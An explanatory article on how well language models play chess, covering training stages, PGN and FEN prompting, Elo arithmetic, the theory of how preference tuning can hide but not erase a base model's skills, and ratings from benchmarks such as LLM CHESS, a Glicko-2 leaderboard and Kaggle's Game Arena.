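# How well language models play chess and other games, and whether preference tuning hides abilities of the base model

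## Background: how language models are trained and how their chess is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People record chess games as text, so a model can play chess by predicting the next move in a game record. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues the user's text, and the programmer Slatton (2023) estimated its chess rating at about 1800, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models did far worse. Slatton's GPT-4 bot lost badly to a chess program that searched to a depth of one. He blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human judgements that helps turn a text predictor into an agreeable assistant, and many readers concluded that this training had suppressed a skill of the underlying model. Whether they were right depends on what each stage of training rewards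 and on what a chess test measures.

### The stages of training

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. The developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. For a text u₁, u₂, …, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it, training raises the sum

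Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where Θ stands for the weights and k for the number of earlier tokens in view. The product is a base model.

On a game record, this objective rewards predicting the move the players would have made, good or bad. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on move two. The model moved its own king out in reply, one of the worst moves available, presumably because people tend to answer the Bongcloud that way. This objective produces decent play only if the games in the training data are decent. GPT-4 was trained on such games; Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying that its pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

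The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further to reproduce good answers to example requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes the gain as learning to produce answers in the right form.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. In the standard RLHF pipeline, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes several answers to one request, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the ranked answers without a reward model. Both methods favour the answers preferred by whoever ranks them, and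 they do this well. For example, people preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT models, an early product of RLHF, to much larger base models guided only by a prompt.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline some requests, and it can do so by rewarding refusals. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists typical training materials: prompts from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, preference data about safety, and material on the model's identity.

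Reinforcement learning for reasoning replaces the judge with a checking program, or verifier, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model receives a reward for a maths answer only if it is correct. One common algorithm samples several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. Models trained heavily this way learn to write out long working before they answer, so they are called reasoning models.

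Developers don't all follow this order. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. Their training data and intermediate models are all public. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses eight stages, with RLHF last. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. A recent "tuned model" may therefore have had a lot of preference tuning or hardly any, so anyone who blames preference tuning for its chess needs to know how much it had.

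None of these stages is aimed at chess. Ettinger and colleagues list long-context reasoning, function calling, coding, instruction following, general chat and knowledge recall as their goals. *Rufus-Air* sorts its instruction data into agent work, coding agents, chat, science, maths and code. The chat data may well include some chess questions, and the big commercial laboratories publish less about their data, but in the published recipes any change in how well a model plays chess is a side effect.

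Tuning can have side effects. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", a loss of factual recall or creativity when developers optimise a model for safety and helpfulness. The A.X K2 team found that reinforcement learning on a single capability often made the model worse at behaviours not included in that training stage, and nearly all such stages leave out chess. The suspicion about tuning was therefore reasonable in 2023.

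The evidence for this was less clear than it looked, though. Slatton called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the "pure completion model", but Carlini points out that it was instruction-tuned, so the famous contrast was between two kinds of tuned model rather than between a base model and a tuned one. Even the label "base" has become less precise. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the second of their base model's three training stages.

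### Two notations and two kinds of prompt

Chess programs exchange games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), and most of the chess games in a model's training data probably have this form. Here is a complete game, the four-move trap known as scholar's mate:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
```

The lines in brackets are headers. The standard, rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), requires seven of them for archived games, including the event, the date and the round. The moves follow the headers in numbered pairs, with White's move first. A capital letter indicates the piece (no letter means a pawn), "x" marks a capture and "#" marks checkmate.

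Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) records a single position. This is the board just before White's last move:

```
r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/4p2Q/2B1P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNB1K1NR w KQkq - 4 4
```

The first field lists the board row by row from Black's back row to White's, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling rights, a square for en passant captures (none here), the number of moves by either player since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

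FEN was harder than PGN for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, even though FEN gives the board directly and a reader of PGN has to reconstruct it from the moves. Carlini wanted to test the model on chess puzzles, which come as FEN, but found that it was only good with the full game text, so he traced each puzzle back to the game it came from. When he replaced the real histories with bizarre but legal ones that led to the same positions, the model solved only about half as many puzzles. A conventional chess engine would have played the same move with either history.

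To get a move out of a completion model, the user breaks the record off where the move should go:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4.
```

Carlini chose the famous names and high ratings in the prompt. He guessed that they made little difference but didn't test this. Small details in such a prompt can matter. When one of his colleagues castled kingside, which PGN writes as O-O, the prompt ended without a space to mark the end of the move. The model continued with "-O", which turned the move into queenside castling, O-O-O.

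A chat prompt puts the same request as a message:

```
You are playing White in a game of chess. The moves so far are
1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6. Reply with your next move only.
```

The chat software wraps this message in markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. The model still predicts text, now as an assistant's reply, and conversations with assistants probably contain much less good chess than game archives do.

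*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model no move history. On each turn the model can ask for a picture of the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it must phrase each action exactly as the instructions require.

### What an Elo rating means

An Elo rating is a number from which one can compute the expected result between two players. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

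E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half. Suppose A has 1800 and B has 1600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games A should collect about 76 points, perhaps from 76 wins and 24 losses, perhaps from 52 wins and 48 draws. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same .76 for a lead of 198 to 206 points. (RLHF reward models commonly use the same kind of curve, under the name Bradley-Terry, with answers in place of players.)

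Researchers use the formula in reverse to estimate a language model's rating from its results. Kolasani and colleagues play a model against a chess engine at several skill levels, treat the engine's ratings as fixed, and find the rating at which the model's expected total score equals its actual score. A few dozen games give only a rough estimate. By their formula for the standard error, 30 games against an opponent of equal strength give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 124 points.

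The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 to every player's rating in a pool would not change any prediction, so the absolute numbers depend on where the pool starts. FIDE calls its own scale arbitrary. The chess server Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, while Chess.com lets them choose their starting rating, and the two servers use different rating formulas. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* says that ratings compare players within one pool and cannot be transferred directly from one server to another.

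This applies to most of the ratings quoted for language models. Slatton's figure of 1800 comes from a model that beat the engine Stockfish at a level labelled 1700 and lost to it at a level labelled 2000. Kolasani and colleagues used a different engine, Dragon 1. They put its lowest level at about 250 on the Chess.com scale and added 125 points for each level above that. A model rated 1800 by the first method and one rated 1300 by the second might differ by more or less than 500 points.

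### How illegal moves add up

Unlike a chess engine, a language model can make illegal moves, and even a low error rate can make at least one illegal move likely over a whole game. If each of a model's moves is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n moves are all legal is pⁿ.

| Legal-move rate | Clean 40-move games |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 98% | 45% |
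| 95% | 13% |

If the first illegal move forfeits the game, a drop in the legal-move rate from 99% to 98% makes the model forfeit a further fifth of its games, though the drop would look small in a table. Tuning could therefore make a model look much worse at chess without much change in the quality of its legal moves.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. The LessWrong post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that a well-prompted ChatGPT played legal moves until somewhere around moves 20 to 30 and then began to play illegal ones, so an average taken over short games would overstate its legal-move rate. Retries also affect the results. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts. If a model with a 98% legal-move rate made its errors independently, it would fail three times in a row about eight times in a million, and illegal moves would almost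 disappear from the results. Retries don't help a model that keeps proposing the same illegal move.

### Capability and performance

In the LLM CHESS games against an opponent that moved at random, models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to produce a valid action and only 3% by checkmate. These games therefore mostly don't measure how well the models play chess.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, or capability, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on one occasion under one set of conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a model that fails a test because of the prompt format to a child who fails because of the question's wording. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point, that a failure in performance need not mean the capability is absent.

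*Elicitation* means closing the gap with methods such as better prompts, repeated sampling or extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which better elicitation made more difference on some agent tasks than using a newer version of the model.

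The distinction is also easy to abuse, since a defender of any model can explain away any failure by assuming that the model has the skill and nobody has found the right prompt yet. Sometimes this assumption is easy to test. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models did not offer a certain type of solution by default, but produced it in 80 to 87% of trials when the prompt explicitly asked for it. These 90 exploratory trials, added after the main study, show that models can have abilities they don't use by default, but reveal little about how common this is.

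### Four explanations for a weak tuned model

When a tuned model plays badly, there are at least four possible reasons, and they call for different evidence.

| Explanation | State of the ability | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Tuning erased it from the weights | The base model plays well, no prompt helps the tuned model, and retraining takes about as much chess data as teaching a similar model from nothing |
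| Hidden | Still in the weights, but ordinary use doesn't bring it out | The base model plays well, the tuned model plays badly from the same prompt, and a little training or an unusual prompt restores most of the strength |
| Not reached by the format | Intact, but the test asks for it in a form that doesn't draw it out | The tuned model plays well from a completion prompt, and the base model also does badly when the task looks like a chat |
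| Never present | The base model didn't learn it | The base model plays badly under every prompt, and its training data held few games |

The cleanest test is to give both the completion prompt and the chat prompt to a base model and to the tuned model made from it. If both models play well from the game record and badly in the chat, the format is causing the bad play. If the tuned model plays worse than the base model from the same game record, tuning has changed something. The 2023 comparison could not separate these effects because the chat models and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differed in both tuning and prompt format, and none of them was a base model. About all one can say is that GPT-4 probably had the ability to play well before preference tuning, given the strong games in its training data, while other companies' models may never have had it.

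Researchers have to retrain a tuned model to tell whether an ability was hidden or removed, and the result is a matter of degree. Any model will learn some chess from enough games, so recovery alone doesn't show that the ability was hidden. The tuned model has to be compared with a similar model that never knew chess, to see how much faster it learns. If it needs only a hundredth of the data, the ability was hidden, but if it needs half, some of the ability was probably gone.

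Researchers can also test for hidden abilities by examining a model's internal activity. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation, the network's moves changed to match. If a tuned chess model still tracked the board accurately but chose poor moves, that would be some evidence of a hidden ability. Getting the model to play well would be stronger evidence, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

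## What theory predicts preference tuning does to a model's moves

Slatton attributed GPT-4's bad chess to damage from RLHF. The mathematics of preference tuning gives a fairly definite prediction that tuning should make a skill raters ignore show up less often but otherwise leave it unchanged. This prediction assumes an idealised version of training, and real training differs from it in ways that could matter for chess.

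### The objective and its solution

RLHF raises the reward model's score while penalising drift from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as a search for the tuned model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a whole answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. E is the average over the tuning prompts and the tuned model's answers to them. π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the tuned model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the tuned model's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily drift is penalized.

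This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the solution into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

DPO is designed to reach the same solution, so the prediction applies to both methods. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

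Preference tuning normally starts from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. If instruction tuning has already made the model worse at chess, ideal preference tuning preserves that loss of skill. The example below starts from a base model instead.

### Three possible answers to a chess prompt

Suppose a base model answers a chess prompt with a strong move 50% of the time, a weak move 40% of the time, and chatty text without a move 10% of the time. Raters give the chatty text a reward of 3 and both moves a reward of 0. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the probability of the chatty text by e³, about 20, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

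| Answer | Base model | Raters reward chat by 3 | Raters also reward the weak move by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong move | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Weak move | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Chatty text | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Strong moves as a share of all moves | 56% | 56% | 31% |

In the middle case the tuned model looks much worse at chess, because more than two thirds of the time it chats instead of making a move. But the strong and weak moves keep their 5:4 ratio, so discarding the chat and sampling again gives exactly the same distribution of moves as before tuning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) states the general rule that answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, whatever the value of β.

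In the last column, a reward of 1 for the weak move makes it more likely than the strong one, and discarding the chat no longer helps. Any reward above β · log(0.5/0.4), about 0.22 here, would reverse the order, and with β = 0.1 a reward of 0.023 would be enough. Raters could easily produce such a gap without meaning to, because they judge whole answers and a weak move may come with a better explanation. Even then, the tuning has erased nothing, in the sense that someone who knew the rewards could divide out their effect and recover the original probabilities.

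The formula also applies to each prompt separately. Discarding the chat from the tuned model's replies restores the moves the starting model would have played from the same prompt. So if the starting model plays well from a game record but badly from a chat message, filtering the tuned model's replies to the chat message recovers only the bad play.

### How many samples a suppressed move takes

exp(r/β) is never zero, so ideal tuning never takes a possible answer down to zero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a formal proof. There are two exceptions. Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. An absolute ban, such as a rule that the model must never curse, amounts to a reward of minus infinity and also gives zero.

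A probability above zero may still be too small to matter. An answer with probability s takes 1/s samples on average to appear, and the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table keeps the reward of 3 for chat and lowers β.

| β | Probability of the strong move | Average samples until it appears | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
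| 1 | 0.17 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 82 | 246 |
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 33,000 | 98,000 |

At β = 0.1 the average is about two trillion. Repeated tuning can have the same effect as lowering β. Some developers periodically reset the reference, so that the penalty measures drift from the latest model instead of the original one. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of tuning with these resets act like a single round with β divided by k. Four mild rounds at β = 1 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.25, the bottom row of the table.

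Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, call such answers "effectively invisible". They calculate that a tester who draws 8,192 samples and sees no success can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of success is below about 0.00037. The probability of the strong move in the bottom row is one-twelfth of that, so the tester would most likely miss it.

Sampling also helps only if someone can recognise a good answer. For chess, a rules program is enough to discard conversational text, and an engine could pick out the strong moves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that choosing the best of N samples works if and only if the model has good "coverage", meaning roughly that it gives good answers a probability of at least about 1/N. The model's average prediction error can be a poor guide to coverage because it provides little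 information about rare answers.

In the terms of the four explanations above, then, ideal preference tuning can hide chess very thoroughly but can't remove it.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the developer can set the answer probabilities for each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes chat replies friendlier also changes the weights that process game records. Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of the weights that produces the ideal distribution. The training algorithms are also approximate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that they often optimise substitutes for the objective.

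The objective also covers only the tuning prompts. If these include no unfinished PGN records, neither the reward nor the KL penalty applies to such records. The objective then does nothing to preserve the model's play from them, and the formula doesn't predict how that play will change. This is probably the most important gap for chess, because the famous 2023 comparison used a kind of input that preference tuning may hardly have included.

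Even on prompts that the tuning covers, the penalty does little to protect rare answers. In the example with β = 1, the untouched base model scores 0.30 on the objective, the ideal tuned model scores 1.07, and a model that has stopped producing moves scores 0.70. Losing the moves lowers the score, but only by a finite amount. With β = 0.25, the gap between the ideal model and the one with no moves shrinks to about 0.00001. Training is noisy and would not reliably favor the ideal model over such a small difference, so a developer who tunes hard can't count on the model keeping the trace of its old play that the formula predicts.

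There is some evidence that models lose skills in real training. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a verifier often comes with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills, and attributes this partly to the usual form of the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal tuning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones can't lower the chance of at least one success in k samples, yet the models they tested could solve fewer questions after training. Such a drop would be harder to interpret after preference tuning, because even ideal tuning can make correct answers rarer if raters prefer something other than correctness.

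### What rankings leave out

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue that preference tuning has a separate problem because raters say which of two answers is better, but not by how much.

In this theory, a language model consists of a fixed set S of "circuits", which are procedures learned in pretraining, and a routing system that assigns each request to a circuit. Tuning can change the routing but not the circuits. There are far more possible requests than circuits or internal representations, so the model can't send every request to its ideal circuit. The other assumptions favor preference tuning. The developer has unlimited computing power and unlimited, error-free comparisons between any two circuits on any request.

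They prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from such comparisons, there is some goal for which the best possible routing achieves more than the learned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. The proof sorts requests into groups that the model can barely distinguish but that have different best circuits. Any algorithm must underuse the best circuit for at least one group. The proof then chooses a goal with high stakes for that group and low stakes for the others. Changing the stakes leaves every ranking unchanged, so the algorithm cannot learn from comparisons which group has the high stakes.

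Zhao and colleagues also give a small example of how this happens in RLHF. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| | Direct answer | Alternative | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on request 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Ranking points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The model can't distinguish the three requests, so it must use one procedure for all of them. Earlier work showed that RLHF then amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Backtracking has the highest total value, but it never ranks first on any request, so direct answers get the most points.

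A model backtracks when it flags a step in its working as possibly wrong and goes back to try another. Zhao and colleagues found that most backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 served no purpose on the problems they checked. They argue that it works as insurance, because the model can't predict when it will need to backtrack. On any one problem, backtracking usually looks wasteful, so raters mark it down. To test this, they gave Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, 50 questions with two correct answers each, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

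That test is somewhat unfair to backtracking, because both answers were always correct, which excludes the cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that bad goals exist for every model, but winning at chess might not be one of them. A small number of numerical scores is enough to avoid most of the loss. Game results are numerical scores, so a developer who trained on them wouldn't face this limit.

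The argument gives a plausible reason why a preference-tuned model might choose moves hastily, if checking several candidate moves looks long-winded to raters. But it can't show that chess ability survives tuning, because one of its premises is that tuning leaves every circuit intact.

### Is tuning a thin layer?

That assumption is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues originally claimed in 2023 that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). If this is right, a chat model should still have its base model's chess ability, even if tuning hides it.

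Supporters point out that a thousand examples can turn a base model into a good assistant, that changing a small fraction of the weights is often enough, and that sometimes a prompt is sufficient. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds an experiment in which occasional words from a small tuned model narrowed a much larger base model's outputs to the range typical of tuned models.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the claim measurable by asking how short a program with access to the model's weights can be and still reach a given score on a task. Before any adaptation, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Tuning further shortened the programs needed for good scores. The pretrained 7B model needed a program of about five million bits to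 reach its best maths score, while the tuned version gained little from programs longer than ten thousand bits. This may be partly because the tuning data included training problems from the same benchmark.

Reasoning may be less superficial, as *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues, although *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovered most of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning by replacing only a few of the base model's decisions.

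Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that instruction tuning and RLHF produce a different model rather than adding a removable layer, because they update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin expects trade-offs in what the resulting model can do. Only external filters, which check a model's inputs and outputs, are separate from the model. Lin's example is the political censorship in DeepSeek-R1, which is partly in such filters and partly in the weights. Outside groups reduced the part in the weights by further training or by editing the weights directly, and the model largely kept its benchmark scores. Lin concludes that the censorship is "partly editable", rather than permanent or detachable like a mask.

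The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Lin is right that tuning changes shared weights, but the change can still be small and easy to reverse, as R1 suggests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that it takes little information to bring out maths, translation and instruction following in a base model, but developers want a tuned model to do all of these, and they don't usually tune for chess. The result therefore doesn't show that tuning for maths leaves chess ability intact. R1's refusals are also a different case, because training added them, whereas bad chess would be the loss of an ability that training neglected. The measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use would work for chess too. It would express the retraining test for hidden and removed abilities as the number of bits of information needed to get good play out of a base model, its tuned version, and a model that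 never learned chess.

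## How well deployed models play chess: ratings, tournaments and puzzles

Nearly every model that companies offer to the public has been tuned, so its chess rating reflects both the abilities that tuning preserved and any that it added. In late 2026 the best deployed models play about as well as a strong club player. Some others, with reasoning switched off, rate below a program that moves at random. Ratings for the same model also differ between tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated about 2200 on one and about 1150 on another, so readers need to know how each test works to interpret its ratings.

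### Games against a random mover

Kolasani and colleagues tested over 50 models in LLM CHESS, where a model requests the board or the legal moves before it moves. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked its moves at random. A game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw.

| Result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
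| Loss through invalid actions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Loss by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

These averages cover 44 models and leave out more than ten that scored nothing at all, so they are somewhat flattering.

Qwen2.5-Max never ended a game with an invalid action, but it drew 29 of its 30 games. Almost all of them ran to the move limit because it could not force checkmate, even against an opponent that wasn't trying to stop it. Kolasani and colleagues also checked individual moves with the engine Stockfish, counting a move as a blunder if it cut the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a model without reasoning training, blundered on 31.3% of its turns, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini, a reasoning model.

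They then rated the better models against the Dragon engine. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers), had the highest rating, 758. The average Chess.com player is rated 611, and the random mover was rated −122.

The 758 rating doesn't fit all of o3's results equally well. Against the Dragon level labelled 750, o3 scored 71.9%, which on its own implies a rating of about 950, including the 35 points the researchers add because the models always play Black. The overall estimate can be as low as 758 only if o3 did worse against the weaker levels than its rating predicts. The likely reason is timeouts and invalid actions, which count as losses here and help a weak opponent as much as a strong one.

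Some models also lost games because of how they had to ask for information. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random mover in the standard set-up. It scored 96.7% when the researchers put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that it only had to choose a move. Grok 3 Mini gained ten percentage points from the same change, but that could be noise over 30 games.

The project's website, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, has since combined the results against both opponents into one rating per model. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average Chess.com player.

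### A leaderboard with human-like opponents

A public leaderboard that uses the Glicko-2 rating system covers much newer models. On each turn the model receives the position in FEN and as a text diagram, the move history, the opponent's last move and its own earlier working. It gets no list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

The models play each other and a few engines with fixed ratings. Most of these engines belong to Maia, a family of neural networks trained to play like humans of a particular level. The fixed ratings come from the Lichess Classical pool, where Maia-1100 is rated 1628 and Maia-1900 is rated 1816. The random mover is rated 400 because that is the lowest rating Lichess allows. Glicko-2 works much like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

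| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |

The games are expensive, so the samples are small, and the intervals overlap too much for the exact order to mean much. The general level is clearer. A rough conversion based on a survey of players puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on the FIDE scale, GPT-6 Astra at 1760 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1650. The leaderboard's maintainer expects the models to do worse than this against people, because people are better than engines at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

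Chess ratings have risen quickly between model generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, has a rating of 345, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months later, has 1963 at high effort. Conclusions about older models may therefore not apply to newer ones. *ChessArena* (2026) reports over 800 games in which none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, but it tested models from the o3 and Gemini 2.5 generation. More than a dozen entries on the Glicko-2 leaderboard are now rated above Maia-1100.

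### What reasoning adds

The gap between reasoning models and the rest in LLM CHESS could have causes other than reasoning, since reasoning models also tend to be newer. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative, and the Glicko-2 leaderboard lists several models both ways.

| Model | Reasoning at high effort | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1430 (1277 to 1582, 39 games) | 487 (373 to 600, 59 games) |
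| GPT-5.2 | 1072 (882 to 1261, 62 games) | 645 (534 to 757, 68 games) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 (956 to 1339, 30 games) | 172 (−110 to 455, 8 games) |
| GPT-5.5 | 378 (258 to 498, 38 games) | 103 (−90 to 295, 20 games) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1010 (657 to 1364, 17 games) | 175 (26 to 324, 30 games) |

Reasoning raises the ratings of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 by more than 900 points each. A 900-point lead corresponds to an expected score above 99%. For some other models, the effect is small or unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is rated 157 with reasoning and 107 without, but the 157 comes from only six games.

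More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 has about the same rating at low effort (523) as at the highest setting (501). But Gemini 3 Pro's rating falls from 1963 at high effort (51 games) to 623 at medium (34 games). Most of that drop probably comes from worse legal moves, although its legal-move rate also falls, from 99.7% to 95.2%. If illegal moves were independent, the retry would limit forfeits to about 9% of 40-move games. Forfeits could explain more of the drop if the second attempt usually fails too.

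*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) found the same effect outside full games. Its 3,500 questions cover five kinds of chess understanding, and turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 79.3%, but it used about seven times as many tokens.

Part of the explanation may be that models without reasoning depend heavily on having seen similar positions before. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions. The first set contained positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, the second contained positions reached after ten random moves by each side, and the third had kings and other pieces placed at random. All the models played worse and proposed illegal moves much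 more often as the positions became less familiar, although the rules were the same in all three sets. With little or no reasoning, the models played no better than random in the third set.

That last comparison is a bit harsh on the models, because Pleiss and colleagues score an illegal move as the worst possible blunder and their random player only makes legal moves. A model whose legal moves were all sensible could still score the same as the random player. The result still helps to explain the terrible scores in LLM CHESS, because a random opponent soon produces positions that no one has ever played, and models without reasoning are weakest in those positions.

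### Models against each other

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day chess exhibition. Eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI competed, and o3 won, according to the chess news site Chessdom. The organisers also ran at least 40 games per pairing that were not broadcast, because a short knockout is weak evidence of which model is stronger.

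*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full ranking of models available in February 2026. Each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays White in 20 of them. The model receives the position in FEN and the move history in PGN, but no list of legal moves. If its move is illegal, the only feedback it receives is that the move was invalid, and after four failed attempts it loses the game.

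| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |

The lowest-rated model's rating is set to 0. Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3 corresponds to an expected score of 86% against it. When the researchers analyzed the games with Stockfish, they found that the players were roughly level in the opening. The stronger models pulled ahead in the middlegame, where models can rely less on remembered moves.

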